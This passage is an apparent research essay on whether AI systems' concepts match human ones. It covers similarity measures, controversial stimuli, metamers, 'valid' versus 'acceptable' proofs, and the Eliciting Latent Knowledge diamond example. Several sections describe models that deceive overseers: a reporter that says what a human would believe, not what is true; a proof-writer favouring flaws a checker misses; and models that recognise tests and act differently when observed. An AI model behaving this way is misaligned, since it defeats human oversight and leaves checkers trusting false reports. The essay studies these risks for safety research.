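All these experiments use inputs chosen in advance. Another approach is to look for the inputs on which networks disagree most. Saha, He and Khosla (2026) did this in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* by scoring each input separately. They rotated many models' vectors to match a common average as closely as possible. Then they measured how closely the models' vectors agreed on each of a set of images that they had not used to find the rotations.

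For 21 vision models, the rotations worked well on the new images. When one model's vector for an image was rotated into another model's space, the nearest of the 5,000 image vectors there belonged to the same image between 64 and 87 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher for images that clearly showed a typical member of a category than for cluttered, ambiguous or unusual ones. When networks of one type disagreed about an image, networks of other types mostly did too.

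The same was true of sentences. The models agreed most about everyday scenes, such as someone sitting in a chair, and least about technical statements, fragments and scraps of web pages. They also agreed more about predictable sentences, though the correlation was only 0.19 after Saha and colleagues accounted for other properties. An average score can therefore be high partly because the sample contains many easy inputs.

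Saha and colleagues rank existing inputs, but researchers can also create inputs that make networks disagree. In *Controversial stimuli* (2020), Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte did this with networks that recognise handwritten digits or objects in small pictures. They started with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusted its pixels so that one network became more confident that the image showed, say, a 7 while another became more confident that it showed a 3. People then judged what the finished image showed. When two networks give incompatible answers, at least one must differ from the human judgement.

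Networks that do about equally well on ordinary pictures can perform very differently on this test. The ones that best predicted people's judgements had learned something about which images are likely to occur, as well as how to label them. No network predicted the judgements fully. In 2023, Golan and other colleagues applied the idea to language, using pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite order of probability. Of the models they tested, GPT-2 best matched people's choices, but it too had clear failings. All these networks are old by current standards, so the results are better evidence about the method than about recent models.

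Researchers can also find differences between networks using model metamers, which Jenelle Feather and colleagues described in 2023. A metamer of a photograph is a different input that produces almost the same activations at some layer of a network. To find one, researchers usually start with noise and adjust it until the activations match. If two networks represented all inputs alike, apart from a rotation, every metamer for one would also be a metamer for the other.

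Networks A and B from the earlier example, which agree on every number up to 3, show why this is a strong test. B assigns −5 to both −5 and 5, so these two inputs are metamers for B but not for A. One such pair proves that the networks differ, no matter how many inputs between −3 and 3 they agree on.

Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks that recognise images or sounds. A metamer is a new input that a network responds to as it does to an original photograph or recording. Metamers from late layers were often completely unrecognisable to people. Changes to the networks made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not remove the difference between networks and people. The metamers that people could not recognise also tended to be unrecognisable to other networks, so the networks differed from one another, as well as from people, in which inputs they treated as equivalent.

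### What a search can miss

Searching works better than random sampling when disagreements are rare. According to the earlier calculation, a good chance of finding a difference that affects 1 in 100,000 inputs takes about 300,000 random inputs. A search may find one after a few hundred adjustments. A single success proves that the networks differ, but it doesn't show how often the difference matters in practice. For example, noise images that make two networks give different answers may never occur outside a laboratory.

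A failed search is harder to interpret, because most searches need some indication of which direction to move in. Suppose we look for an input on which A and B differ, using the version of B without a jump. A and B are equal for every input up to 3. If the search starts at 2 and makes small adjustments, none of them increases the difference, so nothing directs the search towards 3. If it starts at 3.5, where A gives 3.5 and B gives 1, each small step upwards increases the difference and the search succeeds. The result depends on the starting point, which is again an input we choose.

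Comparing networks only with each other also cannot reveal a mistake they all share. Two copies of the infrared network, which calls infrared pears apples, agree on every possible image, so a search for inputs on which they disagree will find nothing, and every metamer for one is a metamer for the other. People would have to judge the images to discover the mistake, and someone would have to think of including infrared ones.

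Whatever method the researchers use, they test only some of the possible inputs. They can retrain the networks until the networks agree on all the tested inputs and then search again, but the new search will also leave some inputs untested, and Goodman's riddle applies to those.

The alternative is to prove that two networks agree throughout some range, which requires examining their weights. This is easy for A and B. B's two ReLUs switch on at 3 and 5, so we only need to check three ranges, and both networks follow a straight line in each. But the number of cases can double with each added neuron. In networks that process images, a single layer of 100 ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations of on and off neurons.

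## From today's models to more capable ones

The experiments so far compared existing networks, but people who hope that AI systems will share human concepts often have in mind much more capable systems that nobody has built yet. For these systems, the boundary in a grue-like concept can be a level of ability instead of a date. A concept might match the human one on every case that today's models can handle and differ from it on cases that only stronger models can handle.

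Ability is a less arbitrary boundary than Goodman's *t*. Nothing happens to emeralds at *t*, so it would be a strange coincidence if the stones dug up afterwards were all blue. But a stronger model usually differs from its predecessors in size, training data and training methods, any of which could affect its concepts.

### Three ways to extrapolate

Someone who has measured high agreement might go on to make any of three predictions:

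- The same models will agree on new inputs. For example, two models that agree about ordinary photographs will also agree about infrared ones.
- Stronger models will agree on the same inputs. The next generation will arrange ordinary photographs at least as similarly as the present one does.
- Stronger models will agree, with each other and with us, on inputs that only they can handle.

Researchers can already test the prediction about new inputs, as they did with molecules and altered text. They have to wait for someone to train stronger models before they can test whether those models agree on ordinary photographs. In the meantime, they can at least extrapolate from the trend in existing models' scores.

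We cannot yet measure agreement on inputs that only stronger models can handle. CKA and mKNN need paired inputs, so that each vector from one network has a counterpart from the other. Huh and colleagues could compare vision models with language models only because Wikipedia's images came with captions. A stronger model has no vectors to compare until someone builds it. The inputs may not exist yet either, if they are things like plans or proofs that only a stronger model could produce. We also could not compare the model with people on these inputs, because people cannot judge them.

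Researchers can often feed a hard input to a weak model anyway and get a vector. But if the model can't tell a sound argument from a flawed one, its vectors don't show how it would separate the two if it could. A low agreement score might reflect only the weak model's lack of ability, and a high one might mean that both models fail in the same way, as the models of materials seemed to do on unfamiliar molecules. Once two stronger models exist, researchers can compare them on hard inputs, but they might share a concept that differs from ours.

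### Valid proofs and accepted proofs

Mathematics provides a realistic pair of concepts that could diverge in this way:

- A proof is *valid* if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps.
- A proof is *acceptable* if a competent checker would probably accept it.

Suppose a checker has time to examine only 100 steps of a proof and never misjudges a step she examines. If a proof has 100 steps or fewer, she reads all of it, so she accepts it exactly when it is valid. For a longer proof, she examines 100 steps chosen at random and accepts it if she finds no errors.

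| Proof | Valid? | Chance that she accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 80 steps, none flawed | Yes | 100 per cent |
| 80 steps, one flawed | No | 0 per cent |
| 10,000 steps, none flawed | Yes | 100 per cent |
| 10,000 steps, one flawed | No | 99 per cent |
| 10,000 steps, ten flawed | No | about 90 per cent |

Suppose a company labels short proofs and uses them to train a model to judge proofs. A model that has learned "valid" and one that has learned "acceptable" agree on all of these proofs. A similarity score computed on short proofs may not distinguish the models either, because they could represent all the short proofs identically. But when another model starts writing proofs of 10,000 steps, the model that learned "acceptable" will accept every proof with a single flaw, and the one that learned "valid" will reject it.

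The checker may do even worse than the table suggests. If training rewards the proof-writing model whenever she accepts a proof, it will favour the kinds of flaw she overlooks. The concepts can also diverge in the other direction, because a more cautious checker might reject every proof she could not follow to the end, including many valid ones.

Mathematicians already face a milder version of this problem. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, containing results from an unreleased AI model. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports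 that it also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were released without full verification. People can recognise a sign error once they find it, so these manuscripts are not known to be too hard for people to check. So far the main difficulty is the time it takes to read them, although Mint adds that mathematicians have questioned whether the solutions are clear enough for others to understand.

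OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This moves the boundary a long way, because a computer checks the ten-thousandth step as thoroughly as the first. It does not remove the boundary, because a valid formal proof can still prove something slightly different from what people meant, and a person has to read the formal statement and its definitions to find out. These are usually much shorter than the proof, so reading them is easier than checking the whole proof.

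"Acceptable" is much less contrived than "grue". Neither definition mentions a date, a length or a level of ability, and the concepts diverge only because checkers have limits. "Acceptable" is also a useful concept, since a journal editor might well want to predict which proofs referees will accept.

The gemmologist's observations fit "green" and "grue" equally well. The training labels, however, record which proofs the checker accepted, so if she makes even one mistake on a short proof, a model that has learned "acceptable" can fit her labels better than a model that has learned "valid".

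Simplicity might still favour "valid", since predicting a checker's verdict seems to require knowledge of both logic and the checker. But a checker's habits could be easier to learn than the logic of a difficult argument, so it is hard to predict which concept training would produce.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a problem with the same structure, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the *predictor*, works out what a camera will show after a given series of actions. The system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good.

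To guard against this, the designers add a *reporter*, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on cases in which a weak AI chose the actions, so that people can tell what happened and give correct answers. Two quite different reporters would do perfectly on these cases:

- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
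- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

The reporters disagree once a stronger AI finds a way to steal the diamond that no viewer could detect. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. "What is true" corresponds to "valid", "what a person would believe" to "acceptable", and the ability of the AI that chooses the actions to *t*.

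Christiano and colleagues initially find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the predictor must already contain the relevant information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. But a human simulator would have the same error on the training cases, and it is not obvious which of the two training would find. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so the possibility of a human simulator is enough reason to look for a better method. Estimating how likely training is to produce a human simulator would require further evidence.

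They also consider adding more cameras and sensors. This would help in the way that Lean helps with proofs, but they expect it could fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans.

Similarity scores would help little here, even if researchers had all the hard cases. The two reporters can share a predictor and differ only in the readout, like the networks with the plain and capped readouts. CKA computed at the predictor would then be 1 across all videos, including those of undetectable thefts.

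### Extrapolating the trend

Huh and colleagues suggest that the next generation of bigger and better models may be even more alike, because agreement has risen as models have improved. This is a reasonable expectation, but it too generalises from observed cases, and a grue-like rival fits the same data. In the following invented example, researchers have measured agreement in models up to level 5.

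| Level of ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured agreement | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | ? | ? |
| "Agreement keeps rising" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| "Agreement rises to level 5, then falls" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Most people would sensibly give a low probability to a turn immediately after the last measured model, because it would be a suspicious coincidence. But the straight line reaches 1, the maximum score, at level 10, so the trend can't continue past that point. Huh and colleagues give one reason why it might level off earlier. A picture and its caption contain different information, so agreement between vision and language models may be limited by the information that pictures and captions share. The measurements up to level 5 don't show whether the line will level off or turn down, or at what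 point.

The real trend is also less regular than the invented one, as Koepke and colleagues found with recent language models. Even a steady rise to a perfect score on Wikipedia's images would show only that stronger models agree more on those inputs. They could still disagree about which 10,000-step proofs are valid.

### Views about stronger models

People who accept much the same evidence about today's models expect different things of stronger ones. Huh and colleagues expect models to keep converging towards a shared model of reality. They suggest that larger models may make fewer false statements if their training data are varied and complete enough. Their view gives some reason to expect stronger models to use the concept "valid" rather than "acceptable", since a model that relied on invalid proofs would eventually make mistakes in other tasks, such as writing software. However, "acceptable"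 is also useful in any task that people grade. Their argument covers only systems that perform well on many tasks, and they allow that a system built for one purpose might find shortcuts, or effective representations that have little to do with reality.

Wentworth is also fairly optimistic. He expects that people will mostly be able to learn the unfamiliar concepts AI systems use. Someone with no concept of snow, for example, soon recognises it as a distinct kind of thing after moving somewhere snowy. He makes an exception for systems with so much computing power that their concepts would not fit in a human brain. This leaves open when that exception begins to matter. Being able to learn a concept also does not help people who have not noticed that the model uses it.

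Others expect concepts to become more human-like and then less so. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), a post that Evan Hubinger stresses is his own interpretation of Olah's views, describes how easily people can understand models as they get stronger. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Still stronger models are clearer again. For example, Olah, who studies what the parts of neural networks respond to, found that the image network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human level, after which concepts would remain crisp but become "quite alien".

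The rising part of the curve has some support from image networks, but the fall was a conjecture about models that did not exist. Hubinger suspects that the fall comes from assuming that people interpret models without help, and that with suitable assistance they might continue to understand stronger models. The curve also describes how well people understand a model, not how well models agree with each other. If all strong models arrived at the same alien concepts, their CKA with one another could rise while their concepts moved further from ours.

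An unfamiliar concept may also be better than the one it replaces. At the speed of an airliner, Newton's formula for momentum agrees with Einstein's to about one part in 3 trillion. At nine tenths of the speed of light, Einstein's formula gives 2.3 times as much momentum as Newton's, and experiments support Einstein's. A model in 1850 that departed from the human concept of momentum in this way would have been right. To know whether a stronger model's concept is an improvement or a mistake, we need a way to check the new cases.

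Some critics attribute today's agreement to human selection of the data, and think future agreement depends on the source of the data rather than the models' ability. Most of the data come from instruments designed for human senses and concern things of a human size. A model trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics, or on the distribution of galaxies, might develop concepts with no human counterpart. If these critics are right, stronger models would keep resembling us as long as they learned mainly from human data, but even a model of today's ability could diverge if it learned mainly from its own experiments. Human selection of the data explains the present agreement at least as well as the Platonic hypothesis does, though the examples of alien concepts are still speculative.

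In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit is more concerned about optimisation, and uses goodness as an example. A model's idea of what is good might match ours in a very large number of cases, but a powerful system searching for whatever best fits its idea may find a case where the two differ, as with the apple and the toaster. This is less of a danger if goodness is a natural abstraction in a strong sense. Kulveit says he doesn't know whether it is, and the two ideas would look similar in ordinary cases either way.

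### Recording a prediction in advance

Researchers could get better evidence by using weaker models to predict how the next one will classify cases that the weaker models cannot handle. For the example of proofs, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect 100 long proofs that current models judge no better than chance. Half are valid, and half contain one flaw that someone has planted where a human checker would probably miss it. Researchers confirm with Lean which proofs are valid, but give the models only the ordinary written versions.
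2. Use the weaker models' behaviour on shorter proofs to predict the next model's verdict on each long one. If the models have been learning "valid", the next one should reject the flawed proofs. If they have been learning "acceptable", it should accept most of them.
3. Publish the predictions, with probabilities, before anyone runs the next model on the proofs.
4. Run the model and score the predictions.

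A common way to score them is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25. Suppose one forecaster gives each flawed proof a 0.9 chance of rejection, another gives it 0.2, and the new model rejects 40 of the 50. The first forecaster's score is 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.9², or 0.17. The second's is 0.8 × 0.8² + 0.2 × 0.2², or 0.52. The 50 valid proofs are included to detect a model that rejects every long proof.

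Unlike further high scores on short proofs, this result could favour one hypothesis over the other, because "valid" and "acceptable" now lead to different predictions. However, a model might have learned "valid" but lack the ability to find the flaws, so researchers should also check whether it can find them when someone points to the right page.

The same test could show how informative similarity scores are. Researchers could repeat it with several families of models, including some whose members agree closely on short proofs and some whose members do not. If predictions about long proofs were more accurate for the families with high agreement, the scores would carry some information about harder cases.

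Models increasingly recognise tests, so they can respond to whether an input is being observed. Researchers should therefore make the proofs look like ordinary work and mix them in with it. They should also keep the proofs out of the next model's training data so that the cases are still new to it.

The test works only where people or their tools can independently check the answers. Researchers can repeat it with each new generation of models, using harder proofs each time. A series of successful predictions would be a good reason to trust the next one, although "the predictions succeed up to level *c*" would fit the same record. A failure would warn researchers, while they can still check the answers, that the concepts may be diverging.
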